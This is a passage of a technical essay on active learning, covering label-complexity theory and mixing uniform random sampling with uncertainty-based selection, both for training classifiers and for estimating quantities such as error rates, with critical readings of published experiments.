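K is the slope asymmetry of the loss. Changing the prediction for an item changes the loss by some amount under each of the two labels, and K is the largest possible ratio between those amounts. It is 1 for a loss that counts errors and infinite for the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

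The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely disagreement among near-best models spreads over the data. The distance between two models is their average difference in loss, using for each item the label that makes the difference largest. For each item, we take the largest difference from the best model among all models within distance ρ of it. θ is the smallest number for which these largest differences average at most θρ, for every ρ. For thresholds on a line, with errors as the loss, the thresholds within distance ρ of the best one together disagree with it on at most a fraction 2ρ of the data, ρ on each side, so θ is at most 2. If the best threshold has an error of 2.5 percent, the leading term is 4 · 2 · 0.025 = 20 percent of the items.

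This theorem gives a weaker guarantee for reward models. The log loss of the Bradley-Terry model is the logistic loss applied to the gap between two scores. If the gaps stay between −c and c, the paper's bound on K is 1 + e^c, or about 21 for c = 3. Even with θ = 1, the leading term then exceeds T, the number of labels if every item is labeled, unless the best model's loss is below about 1.2 percent of its maximum. Judges disagree far too often for that, so Theorem 7 doesn't guarantee any reduction in labels on preference data, though one may still occur.

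A term proportional to L*·T is unavoidable, as the lower bound in Theorem 9 shows. Let η be the best error rate in the class and ε the excess error that the learner may have on top of it. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of items that models in the class can label in every possible combination. For any class with finite d above 1, and any η of at most 1/4 that is at least 2ε, there is a distribution on which every active learner needs on the order of

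dη² / ε²

labels to reach an error of η + ε with probability one half.

The distribution that proves this has one very common item with an obvious label and d − 1 rare items whose labels are almost coin flips. An active learner can ignore the common item, but it still needs many labels for each rare item to find out which label is slightly more frequent, however it chooses them. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the labels lean toward one side by about 8 percentage points, and detecting this takes on the order of 144 labels per item. A passive learner needs about dη/ε² labels in total, because most of its labels are for the common item.

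The two differ by a factor of η, the best achievable error rate. Ignoring constants, no active method can reduce the number of labels needed on problems like this by more than a factor of 10 when the best error rate is 10 percent, or a factor of 4 when it is 25 percent. A rate of 25 percent is realistic for preference pairs on which one judge in four disagrees with the majority.

### A floor of 0.1 on five data sets

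Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that is very close to the coin-flip mix. They trained ten decision trees on bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from the first tenth of the training data, for which they used every label. For each later item they set

p = p_min + (1 − p_min) · disagreement, with p_min = 0.1.

Disagreement here is the largest difference in loss between any two trees. When the loss counts errors, the learner requests the label of every item on which the trees differ and of one in ten items on which they all agree. It doesn't retrain the trees as labels come in. The final classifier is a single decision tree, trained on an unweighted set made by resampling according to the weights.

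The random share of the labels is larger than the floor of 0.1. Every item in the initial tenth gets a label regardless of disagreement, and so does one in ten of the rest, which together make up 19 percent of all items. If the reported label counts include the initial tenth, the random share of the labels was between 23 percent (on yeast) and 48 percent (on adult).

| Data set | Share of labels bought | Error with those labels | Error of passive learner with all labels | Difference in mistakes on the test set |
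|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% | about 8 fewer in 2,000 |
| letter | 75.0% | 13.8% | 13.0% | about 48 more in 6,000 |
| pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% | about 7 fewer in 230 |
| spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 1 or 2 more in 1,380 |
| yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% | about 1 more in 500 |

The paper concludes that the method cut label use substantially with no loss in performance. That is fair for adult and spambase, where the learner skipped more than half the labels. On yeast it skipped fewer than a fifth. On letter it skipped a quarter and made 48 more mistakes, the largest difference in the table by count, though with 6,000 test items it could still be chance. The apparent gain on pima is a difference of about seven test items.

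A bigger problem is that the baseline, a passive learner, had every label. The table shows how close the method came with fewer labels, but not whether the same number of purely random labels would have come just as close. If a tree trained on 1,600 random records from the adult dataset also had an error of about 14 percent, the selection rule would have achieved nothing. The paper's tests on MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 5s also use full supervision as the baseline. Loss-weighting with a linear classifier matched it with less than a third of the labels, and the ten-tree variant matched it with 65.6 percent.

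### Dropping the candidate set

Keeping a set of candidate models is practical for linear classifiers but seems infeasible for neural networks and decision trees. It is also brittle, because if a modeling failure or a numerical approximation makes the learner drop the best model even once, the learner can never recover it. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues designed their 2010 algorithm to avoid both problems.

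For each new item, the learner fits two models to the weighted labels it already has. The first has the lowest weighted error in the class. The second has the lowest weighted error among the models that predict the opposite label for the new item. The gap G between the two errors is the accuracy on past data that the learner would have to give up to change its mind about this item. If G is small, the selection probability is 1. Above a cutoff, it falls roughly in proportion to

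(1/G² + 1/G) · C_0 · ln(k) / (k − 1),

where k counts the items seen so far and C_0 sets how readily the learner asks.

This notion of uncertainty differs from the score u(x). A model can assign a probability of 0.99 in a region where it has seen almost no labels. If another model in the class could reverse that prediction without fitting the other data much worse, G is small and the learner requests the label. The rule requests labels more readily at first. With C_0 = 8, the value used in the paper's experiments, a learner that has seen 1,000 items always requests the next label unless reversing the prediction would raise the weighted error by more than 29 percentage points. After 100,000 items, the cutoff is about 3 points, and an item with a gap of 10 points has a selection probability of about 0.11.

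The guarantees resemble those for loss-weighting. After n items, the chosen model has about the same error bound as a passive learner with n labels. The expected number of labels is at most about 2θηn plus terms that grow more slowly than n, where η is again the best error rate in the class. When the near-best models all make nearly the same predictions, the number of labels grows more slowly than n even if η is well above zero. This condition is related to low Tsybakov noise.

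In three experiments with decision trees, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues plotted test error against the number of labels used, which allows the comparison at equal label counts that the 2009 table lacks. The active learner was barely better than the passive one at telling 3s from 5s, moderately better on all ten digits, and much better on KDDCUP99, the least noisy of the two-class tasks. This pattern fits a bound in which active learning saves fewer labels as the best error rate rises. On the digits, the active learner did better only after an initial phase in which it behaved like a passive one.

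Langford's open-source learning system Vowpal Wabbit implements importance-weighted active learning for models that it updates one item at a time. In their post *The End of the Beginning of Active Learning*, Hsu and Langford declared "theory victory" for this line of work and described the resulting algorithm as competitive with supervised learning wherever supervised learning works. Their main caveat was that the analysis assumes training truly minimizes the loss. A commenter on the post who runs text-labeling projects always adds random items from across the range of classifier scores, and finds that the resulting models are better calibrated. Someone replied with a recommendation to keep a separate, smaller set of random labels for calibration and testing, even with a method that corrects its own sampling bias.

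### Whether active learning can always beat passive learning

The label bounds so far contain θ, so they guarantee savings only when θ is small. Whether active learning could benefit every model class when none of its models is perfect remained open for about two decades. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) showed that it can. The leading term in the number of labels that the best active learner needs does not contain θ, and it is always strictly smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best error rate in the class. This is the same factor η that separates the two lower bounds above, so the 2009 limit is attainable in its leading term.

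Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, describe the idea behind the proof as adaptively isolating regions of high variance, and use a similar strategy to settle a question about passive learning. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) makes the passive baseline more precise by determining, up to constant factors, how many random labels the best passive learner needs for every value of the best achievable error.

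*Activized Learning* (2011) gives an older result that seems to contradict Hanneke's but doesn't. It constructs a family of problems in which half the population sits at a single point with noisy labels, and the best threshold depends on exactly how noisy they are. The number of labels a passive learner needs on these problems grows as 1/ε, and no active learner achieves slower growth on every problem in the family. The two results are compatible because multiplying the label count by a fixed fraction doesn't change its growth rate. At an error rate of 10 percent, that multiplication could still save a great deal of money.

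The large reductions in labeling shown in textbooks come from data without noise. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard example, in which some threshold on a line classifies every point correctly. Passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels to find the threshold to within error ε, and binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of 0.1 percent, that is roughly a thousand labels for passive learning and ten for binary search.

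In some problems between these cases, each item has one correct label but no model in the class gets all of them right, as in the four-group example. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that passive learning can need far fewer examples there than with noisy labels, if any two models in the class differ on only a limited number of items. The learner can memorize the label of each item it has seen, which doesn't help when labels are random. The researchers name active learning in this setting as an open direction where the advantage may be significant. The lower bound of dη²/ε² doesn't settle the question because its proof relies on noisy labels.

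None of this recent theory covers uncertainty sampling with a random share. Hanneke's theorem applies to a purpose-built algorithm and concerns the leading term, which dominates when the target excess error is small compared with η. With 1,000 labels and a large model, the remaining terms may well matter more.

### Known probabilities, independent draws and a weighted minimizer

The weights are only as accurate as the recorded selection probabilities. If labelers skip half of the dull items they receive, such an item's true chance of being labeled is half the recorded one, so its weight should be twice as large. If they skip an item because of what its label would be, no weight based on the item alone can correct the resulting bias. The record also has to include any re-weighting after the draw, such as the OpenAI team's.

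Rounds on a fixed pool need similar care, since IWAL considers each item only once, while an unlabeled pool item can be selected in any round. Suppose a team spends its 1,000 labels in five rounds of 200, with a random share of 0.2. An item with the minimum selection probability has a 0.0004 chance of being selected in each round and about a 0.002 chance overall. If the team combines all five rounds into one training set but weights the item by its chance in a single round, the item gets a weight of 2,500 instead of 500.

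The theorems also assume that items are drawn independently from the population the model will face. Near-duplicates break this assumption. Ten copies of one prompt may use ten labels and carry little more information than one, but the bounds count them as ten independent items. A pool that differs from production traffic also breaks the assumption, and the weights can't correct for the difference.

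Finally, the learner has to return a model with the lowest weighted loss or close to it. Linear classifiers with a convex loss allow this. Decision-tree software only approximates it, so Hsu and Langford wanted more experiments on other kinds of model. If a neural network is large enough to fit every label, its training loss can approach zero under any set of positive weights, so the weighted loss no longer determines which well-fitting model the learner returns.

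## Choosing the mix when labels are used to measure a quantity

Labels can also be used to measure something, such as the fraction of a system's outputs that are bad. No model has to be trained on these labels, so the last problem above doesn't arise. The random share is also much easier to choose. With known selection probabilities above zero, weighting keeps the estimate unbiased whatever the random share is, so the share affects only the variance. The variance has a simple formula, and a team that knows roughly where its model makes mistakes can calculate the share that minimizes it.

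### Defensive mixtures

The idea of protecting an estimate with a random share came to labeling from importance sampling, which estimates an average under a target distribution t by drawing from another distribution g and giving each draw x the weight t(x)/g(x). A good g concentrates on the values that matter most to the average. The method can make an intractable problem easy, but it can also give infinite variance, as Owen notes in *Monte Carlo* (2018).

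The variance can be infinite when g is too small somewhere. For example, if t(x) = e^(−x) and g(x) = 3e^(−3x) for positive x, the weight is e^(2x)/3, which grows without limit. Large values of x are rare under g, but the weights grow so fast that the average squared weight is infinite.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, includes the target distribution itself in the mixture. If a share r of the draws comes from t and the rest from g, the weight becomes

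t(x) / (r · t(x) + (1 − r) · g(x)),

which can never exceed 1/r, however badly someone chose g. A random share of labels is a defensive mixture in which the pool is the target, and this cap is the source of the factor 1/r in the earlier variance bound.

A textbook passage quoted in *Aula 4. Monte Carlo Integration II* (2020) gives the protective component only a small share. That seems reasonable if an expert designed g for the problem. Uncertainty scores from a model trained on a few hundred labels deserve less trust, and the best protective shares in the labeling examples below are much larger.

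### Correcting a model's predictions

Zrnic and Candès combine this kind of weighting with a model's predictions and call the result active statistical inference. Let f_i be the model's prediction for item i, for example the probability that an output is bad. As before, p_i is the item's selection probability, and Q_i is 1 if a person supplies the true label y_i and 0 if not. The estimate of the average label is

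(1/N) · Σ ( f_i + (Q_i / p_i) · (y_i − f_i) ).

The f_i alone would give the average prediction, which is wrong if the model is wrong. The second term uses the labeled items to estimate this error and corrects for it. The weights multiply only the model's errors, so a large weight has no effect on an item the model predicted correctly.

The variance of this estimate is

(1/N) · ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f)² · (1/p − 1) ] ).

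Var(y)/N is the variance that would remain if every item in the pool had a label, because the pool is itself a sample from a larger population. The rest of the variance comes from labeling only some of the items. The selection rule affects only the average of (y − f)²/p, so the best rule minimizes that average within the budget.

Let e be the root mean squared error of the predictions for a given kind of item. Slightly raising the selection probability p for that kind reduces the variance term at a rate of e²/p². If this rate were higher for one kind than another, moving some labels to it would reduce the variance term further, so at the optimum the rate is the same for all kinds. The best p is therefore proportional to e, so items with 25 times the squared error should have five times the chance of selection. As long as no probability reaches 1, the smallest possible variance term is the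 square of the average e, multiplied by N/B.

The uncertainty score u(x) from the first section varies by a larger factor across items than e does. If a model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, e is √(f(1 − f)), which is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.99 and 0.5 for a prediction of 0.5. The best rule would select an item predicted at 0.5 about five times as often as one predicted at 0.99, but a rule proportional to u(x) selects it 50 times as often. So even when the model's confidence is justified, that rule selects too few of the items the model is confident about.

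The best selection rule also depends on the quantity being measured. For a coefficient in a linear regression, Zrnic and Candès show that the selection probability should be proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the item's influence on that coefficient. Labels chosen to measure one quantity precisely may give a poor estimate of another, so a team that expects new questions later has a reason to use a larger random share.

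### A two-group example

Suppose a team wants to know the rate of bad outputs in a pool of 10,000 and can pay for 1,000 labels, a labeling rate of 10 percent. The model gives 10 percent of the outputs a 0.5 probability of being bad, so its squared error on each of them is 0.25. It gives the other 90 percent a probability of only 0.01, but about 4 percent of those are bad, so its average squared error on them is about 0.04.

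The uncertainty score is 1 for the undecided group and 0.02 for the confident group. Scaling these scores to the budget gives selection probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.017.

| Selection rule | Probability, confident group | Probability, undecided group | Variance term | Variance term if 1% of the confident group were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to uncertainty | 0.017 | 0.85 | 2.15 | 0.56 |
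| Linear mix, 50% uniform | 0.058 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Linear mix, 80% uniform | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

Pure uncertainty sampling is by far the worst rule here. It labels about 153 of the 9,000 confident outputs and finds about six bad ones, each with a weight of 59. Each one adds about 0.6 percentage points to the estimated rate, so finding four or eight instead of six changes the estimate by more than a point. If half of the undecided outputs are bad, the true rate is 8.7 percent and the standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for uniform sampling. The 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 283.

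An even mix of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling avoids most of the harm of relying on the scores alone, but it is still slightly worse than uniform sampling. To do better, the mix has to be at least 59 percent uniform. The best uniform share is 84 percent, which makes the variance term only 13 percent lower than under uniform sampling, whereas relying on the scores alone makes it 3.5 times as large.

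The last column covers the case where the model's confidence is justified. Pure uncertainty sampling still does worse than uniform sampling, but only because u(x) is too steep. Both mixes reach 0.21, close to the best possible value of 0.19. The 80 percent share is close to the best in both columns, so in this example a team that can't tell whether its model is overconfident loses little by choosing it.

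### Tuning the share on past labels

Zrnic and Candès use historical labels, if available, to choose the random share r. For each candidate share, they compute each historical item's selection probability p, add up (y − f)²/p, and keep the share with the smallest total. Without historical labels, they suggest a fixed value, and their default is 0.5 when labels arrive one at a time and the model keeps learning from them. In the example, a share of 0.5 would do much better than uniform sampling with a calibrated model and about 10 percent worse with the overconfident one.

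Tuning works only if the historical labels contain some of the model's confident mistakes. With 50 random historical labels, there is about a 15 percent chance that none of them is a bad output from the confident group, in which case the model appears almost perfect there and the tuned share comes out at zero. With 200 labels, that chance is below 0.1 percent. The tuned share needn't be precise, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. In the example, any share between 0.7 and 0.95 keeps the variance term within about 6 percent of its minimum.

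### Robust sampling

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* develops this tuning further. It treats the uncertainty-based rule and the uniform rule as two ends of a path, with a position ρ that runs from 0 (uncertainty) to 1 (uniform). Every point on the path spends the same budget on average. The linear path is the blended rule from the first section, with ρ as the random share r. On the geometric path, the selection probability is proportional to

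p^(1−ρ) · (B/N)^ρ,

rescaled to meet the budget.

The geometric path shrinks the ratios between selection probabilities. At ρ = 0.5, the ratio of 50 in the example becomes √50, or about 7, which is close to the ratio of 5 that suits a calibrated model. This may help explain why the geometric path did best of the three paths the paper compared on survey data. The paper recommends it as the default. In the two-group example, its midpoint has a variance term of 0.64 with the overconfident model, slightly lower than the 0.67 of an even linear mix.

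Unlike the linear path, the geometric path doesn't provide a probability floor. An item with an uncertainty of exactly zero has a selection probability of zero unless ρ = 1, so a team using this path would have to impose a floor separately.

To find the best ρ, the team first labels a burn-in sample, which counts toward the budget, and uses it to train a second model that predicts the squared error ê² for each item. The team then tries a grid of values for ρ and keeps the one with the smallest total of ê²/p. This search always returns ρ = 0 if the team also uses ê to set the original selection probabilities, as Zrnic and Candès suggest. Sampling in proportion to ê is optimal if ê is correct, and the search uses the same ê to compare values of ρ, so it can't detect errors in ê.

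The paper therefore adds a minimax safeguard, which picks the ρ with the best result under the worst error in ê² that the team is willing to consider. Let ε_i be the amount by which ê² is too low for item i. The team assumes that the squares of all the ε_i add up to at most c², and minimizes the largest total of (ê_i² + ε_i)/p_i that this allows. The worst case puts the largest ε_i where the selection probability is smallest, and the total becomes

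Σ ê_i²/p_i + c · √( Σ 1/p_i² ).

Setting c = 0 gives the original search. The second part is smallest under uniform sampling, so a larger c moves the choice toward ρ = 1. The researchers set c by cross-validation.

In the two-group example, suppose ê² is computed from the model's own prediction that 1 percent of the confident group is bad. The search along the linear path then picks a random share of 0.65. If c matches the size of the mistake in ê², the choice rises to 0.84, almost exactly the best share. A real team wouldn't know that size and would have to estimate c from its burn-in labels.

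### What "never worse than uniform" means

The main theorem assumes that the chosen ρ converges to the best point on the path as the pool grows. The estimate is then approximately normal, and its variance is no larger than at either end of the path, because the best point is chosen from a path that includes both ends.

Getting ρ to converge is difficult because the error model has to approach the true errors, which takes enough labels in every region where the model makes mistakes. The result is asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing for a project with 1,000 labels. If the burn-in sample contains no confident mistakes, the team can still choose a rule worse than uniform sampling. According to the paper, a poor choice of the constraint on ε can also leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

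A poor choice of ρ makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In large samples, the confidence intervals also remain valid if the team knows the selection probabilities and none is too close to zero. In smaller samples, the intervals may be misleading as well as wide if the estimate depends on six bad outputs with a weight of 59 each.

### Surveys, census data and text

The experiments in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* used data whose labels were already known. The researchers hid these labels, ran 500 trials per setting with a new selection of labels each time, and compared the effective sample size with that of uniform sampling that also uses the model's predictions.

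The researchers first used a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. When they trained the predictive model on little data, plain uncertainty sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling and varied much more from trial to trial. The robust method did better than both. In a second test, they sampled in proportion to errors estimated from burn-in labels. This did much worse than uniform sampling when the burn-in sample was small, but overtook it as the burn-in sample grew. The robust method was never worse than either, and the selected ρ fell as the error estimates improved.

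The census experiment measured how income varies with age, controlling for sex, in 2019 data from California. The robust method again did better than both alternatives at every burn-in size, while the performance of plain uncertainty sampling depended heavily on the quality of the error estimates.

The three text experiments used GPT-4o's labels as predictions and its stated confidence in each label to select items. They measured the share of news articles that lean right, the effect of hedging words on whether a request seems polite, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Such confidence is often too high, which gives some items a tiny selection probability and a huge weight. Plain uncertainty sampling often produced wide intervals. The paper describes the robust method as "essentially never worse" than either alternative, and sometimes much better.

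These results support the method on five quantities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same outcome on another data set. The 500 trials repeat the choice of which items to label within the same data, so they can't show how often the method would fail on new data.

In a synthetic data set from the paper, with 7,000 items and a budget of 1,400 labels, the typical prediction error was 1 in the middle of the range and 2 outside it, but the error model estimated 0.5 and 2.5. Sampling in proportion to these estimates gave an effective sample size of 1,213, which is 13 percent lower than with uniform sampling. The robust method reached 1,491, which is 6.5 percent higher than with uniform sampling. If the items are spread evenly over the range, no selection rule based on the two regions could gain more than about 7 percent, so the robust method achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

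### Learning the whole selection curve

Mixing uncertainty-based selection with a uniform rule adjusts one number, the random share. OPAL, the method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learns a smooth curve that turns each uncertainty score into a selection probability. The curve is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces, and OPAL sets its few coefficients to minimize the estimated variance. Items with similar scores get similar probabilities, so one badly estimated score can't produce an extreme weight by itself. The paper presents this smoothing as a replacement for a fixed random share.

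OPAL also takes into account the quantity being estimated. In one test, this was an odds ratio comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients under 40 with the odds in older patients. The data had 4,063 younger and 15,533 older patients, and the condition was rarer among the younger ones. Under the paper's variance formula, if the model's errors are equally large in both groups, the best rule selects a younger patient about seven times as often as an older one, while a rule based on uncertainty alone doesn't take the patient's group into account.

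In that test, OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels. This figure isn't comparable with those for robust sampling because its baseline is uniform sampling without predictions, so part of the gain comes from the predictions. In the two-group example, the mix with an 80 percent uniform share has an effective sample size of 1,147 when the baseline uses predictions and about 1,440 when it doesn't. The same caution applies to Zrnic and Candès's claim that active inference can save over 80 percent of the labels that classical methods need.

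The comparison with uncertainty sampling is fairer, since that method uses the same predictions. These experiments already mixed it evenly with uniform sampling, and OPAL did better than the mix. But some of OPAL's advantage comes from how it divided labels between the two groups, since the mix divided them by group size. In a test on protein data, where the groups were more balanced, the two methods performed more similarly. With budgets below 500 labels, both sometimes produced intervals that were too narrow.

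In a breast cancer test, a weak classifier recognized only 8 of 101 cases of the subtype in question. The half-uniform mix had an effective sample size about equal to the number of labels, so the predictions and the selection rule together provided no benefit. OPAL still provided some benefit, especially with larger budgets.

Bad predictions can make an estimate less precise even when items are selected uniformly. In one simulation with groups of unequal size, uniform sampling with predictions gave wider intervals than uniform sampling without them. The correction term removes the bias from bad predictions but adds noise. To limit this noise, the paper multiplies the predictions by a factor λ chosen to minimize the variance, and when λ is zero the predictions have no effect.

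Appendix K.1 of the OPAL paper reports a simulation of how much uniform sampling each method needs to estimate an odds ratio between two groups. In one group, the chance of a positive label rises steeply with a single feature. In the other, the chance stays between 0.3 and 0.5, so the labels are hard to predict everywhere. At each of 20 budgets, the researchers tried a range of uniform shares on a labeled pilot sample, simulated the coin flips many times, and kept the share with the lowest variance.

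The median random share chosen was 0.75 for uncertainty sampling and 0.05 for OPAL. OPAL's chosen share was at most 0.1 at 17 of the 20 budgets. This supports the claim that the smooth curve already provides most of the benefit of a random share. It also suggests that the even mix in the paper's other comparisons may not have been the strongest version of uncertainty sampling.

The 0.75 figure comes from one simulation, and the best share for uncertainty sampling varied considerably with the budget. The paper calls the tuning a diagnostic because it needs labels before the main collection begins and can be inaccurate when the pilot sample is small. A large uniform share also wastes labels when the errors are concentrated in a few places. Still, 0.75 and the 0.84 from the two-group example are both well above the common default of 0.5. Neither number can be used to choose the best share for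 training data, where the aim is a better model and this variance formula doesn't apply.

### A plain random test set

A team that doesn't want to model its errors can simply measure accuracy on a held-out random test set. With m labels and a measured accuracy of a, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / m ).

If a reward model agrees with the judges on 75 percent of 200 held-out preference pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 81 percent. A margin of 3 points requires 800 labels, and a margin of 1 point requires about 7,200.

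As with the chance of finding a group, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of random labels, not their share of the budget. Two hundred random labels give a much less precise estimate for a small category than for the whole pool. If a type of prompt makes up 10 percent of the pool, about 20 of the 200 labels belong to it, and the margin of error for that type is about 19 percentage points.

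In a typical case, using predictions and uneven selection would narrow the overall margin of error only a little. Suppose the reward model is well calibrated, with 95 percent confidence on half of the pairs and 55 percent on the other half. Using its confidence to predict whether it is right reduces the margin from 6.0 to 5.3 points, and also choosing which pairs to label by the best possible rule reduces it to 5.0. To gain that one point, the team has to record every selection probability and accept a test set designed around one model's weak spots.

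## Experiments on classifiers

In experiments on classifiers, adding a random share has helped most when the class of interest is rare and scattered. On small, fairly balanced data sets, a mix of uncertainty and random sampling usually performs between the two pure policies. On large image collections, the best mix changes as labels accumulate. The variance formula from measurement can't predict any of these results. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that compare the mix with both pure policies at the same number of labels, which the 2009 decision-tree tests did not do.

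### Learning when to explore

In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation*, Osugi, Kun and Scott (2005) let the algorithm adjust its own chance of exploring. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest labeled items. Before each label, the algorithm explores with probability p, choosing the unlabeled item farthest from everything labeled so far. Otherwise it chooses the unlabeled item closest to the boundary. After an exploratory label, it is meant to raise p if the model's predictions changed a lot and lower p if they barely changed, always keeping p between 0.01 and 0.99.

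The main test data were checkerboards in two or three dimensions, with 250 points per square and alternating classes. A learner that only refines its boundary can overlook a whole square. The adaptive learner performed roughly as well as the others at first, then outperformed the boundary rule, the farthest-first rule and random selection after 50 to 250 labels, depending on the board. On satellite, photograph and waveform data, which needed little exploration, it performed about as well as the boundary rule. When the researchers flipped 5 to 20 percent of the labels in an image data set, it did better than the other methods after the first 20 to 70 labels, and its advantage grew as they flipped more labels.

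It is less clear that the feedback caused these gains. The printed update multiplies p by 0.1 · e^d, where d measures the change in predictions and lies between −1 and 1 in practice. That factor is at most about 0.27, so every exploratory step lowers p, even a successful one, and four steps are enough to take it from 0.99 to below 0.01. Yet the paper describes frequent early exploration. The printed factor may be a misprint for e^(0.1d), which would fit that description better because p would then need at least 46 exploratory steps to fall that far. Either way, the farthest-first rule does not draw items uniformly, so its labels can't serve as a fair test set.

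Osugi and colleagues also describe an algorithm by Pandey and colleagues that is closer to a random share, because it chooses between the boundary rule and uniform random selection. It scores each choice by the change in error on the labeled items. This feedback is biased because the learner selected many of those items.

Hsu and Lin (2015), in *Active Learning by Learning*, used importance weights to correct this kind of feedback. Their method treats several selection rules, including random sampling, as the options in a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks an option, sees a reward and gradually favors the options that gave high rewards. The reward is the classifier's importance-weighted accuracy on its labeled items, and the case for importance weights is strongest when they are used to measure accuracy. Including random sampling keeps every selection probability above zero.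 On small benchmark data sets, the method usually performed about as well as the best of its component rules, without anyone needing to know in advance which rule was best.

### The 2010 challenge and an even mix

*Results of the Active Learning Challenge* (Guyon, Cawley and colleagues, 2011) reports on a contest in which entrants could request a limited number of labels for problems like those in handwriting recognition, document classification and drug design. According to *How to Select Information That Matters* (Beyer, Krempl and Lemaire, 2015), the overall winners combined random and uncertainty sampling. Lemaire helped organize the contest and so was in a position to know.

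However, a contest compares whole systems, so an entry may win because of its classifier. The entry that Lan, Shi and colleagues (2011) described in *An Active Learning Algorithm Based on Parzen Window Classification*, which Beyer and colleagues cite as an example of the combination, also relied on a pair of classifiers. Two other papers from the contest suggest that the advantage of mixing is modest. Cawley (2011), in *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, found that purely random selection was competitive with more complex approaches when the classifier was a carefully regularized ridge regression. In initial experiments, Hu, Lindstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Frontier of Uncertainty Space*, found that adding exploration to uncertainty sampling improved results on some of the contest's data sets but not all.

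Beyer and colleagues then tested the mix by itself. Their version alternates between a random item and the most uncertain one, starting with the random one, so r is 0.5. They compared it with both pure policies using five classifiers on five data sets of 210 to 392 items, with a budget of 40 labels. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation gave 100 comparisons per data set for each pair of policies. The table shows how often one policy had the higher accuracy after 40 labels, leaving out ties. An asterisk marks a difference reported as statistically significant in the paper.

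| Classifier | Mix beat uncertainty | Mix beat random | Uncertainty beat random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parzen window | 63%* | 48% | 38%* |
| Hoeffding tree | 49% | 55% | 53% |
| Naive Bayes | 46% | 59%* | 61%* |
| Three nearest neighbors | 19%* | 65%* | 81%* |
| Logistic regression | 45% | 51% | 53% |

The mix never did significantly better than both pure policies. With the Parzen window classifier, where uncertainty sampling was harmful, the mix did about as well as random sampling. With nearest neighbors, where uncertainty sampling was excellent, the mix lost much of the gain. The paper suggests that a mix may help avoid the worst case when a team can't run tests on held-out data, which is a reasonable reading of the table.

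The paper also claims that the mix never did worse than both pure policies at once, but its results contain an exception. With logistic regression after 20 labels, the mix won only 44 percent of comparisons with uncertainty sampling and 43 percent of those with random sampling, both marked as significant. A second set of results for the same comparison gives 53 and 48 percent, neither significant. The two sets differ in a setting that should affect only a fourth method, so the exception was probably due to chance. The discrepancy also suggests that the significance marks overstate the certainty, as expected when the 100 comparisons reuse the same few hundred items.

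These percentages don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. With 40 labels, half of them random, the discovery formula gives a 64 percent chance of picking at least one item from a group that makes up 5 percent of the pool, and an 18 percent chance for a group that makes up 1 percent. An experiment this small can detect some effect of exploration on common groups, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

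### Rare and scattered positives

In *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* (2020), Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment in which those rare groups matter. For each place in a batch, their method, Hybrid Active Learning (HAL), picks the most uncertain item with probability p and an exploratory item otherwise. One version draws the exploratory items uniformly at random, so the random share is r = 1 − p. Another version, Gaussian exploration, favors items far from the labeled ones.

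The main data set had 100,000 points in 300 clusters. Ten of those clusters were positive, and the researchers removed points from them until only 0.5 percent of all points were positive. A small neural network started with no labels and received 100 per round, up to 14,000. The researchers tried random shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the results over 100 runs.

One measure was recall at a precision of 0.9, which is the share of all positives the classifier finds when at least 90 percent of the items it marks as positive really are. After 6,000 labels, balanced mixes had much higher recall than purely random or purely uncertainty-based selection. A random share of 0.2 also did better than one of 0.8, but the two performed about equally on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives.

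The discovery formula helps explain why both extremes did badly. If the ten positive clusters are equally large, each makes up 0.05 percent of the pool.

| Random share | Random labels among 6,000 | Expected share of positive clusters hit by a random label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 78% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 95% |

Pure random sampling reaches nearly every cluster but yields only about 30 positive labels, or three per cluster. Uncertainty sampling can collect more labels around a positive cluster once finding a first positive item has made the model unsure about the area. A random share of 0.2 leaves 4,800 labels for this. Uncertainty sampling can also find a few clusters by chance, so the table understates what a small random share achieves.

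Gaussian exploration gave the largest gain reported in the paper. When it was used for half the labels, the network needed fewer than 2,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with 14,000. A uniform random share gave no such reduction in these results, and Gaussian exploration doesn't provide the known selection probabilities that weighting requires.

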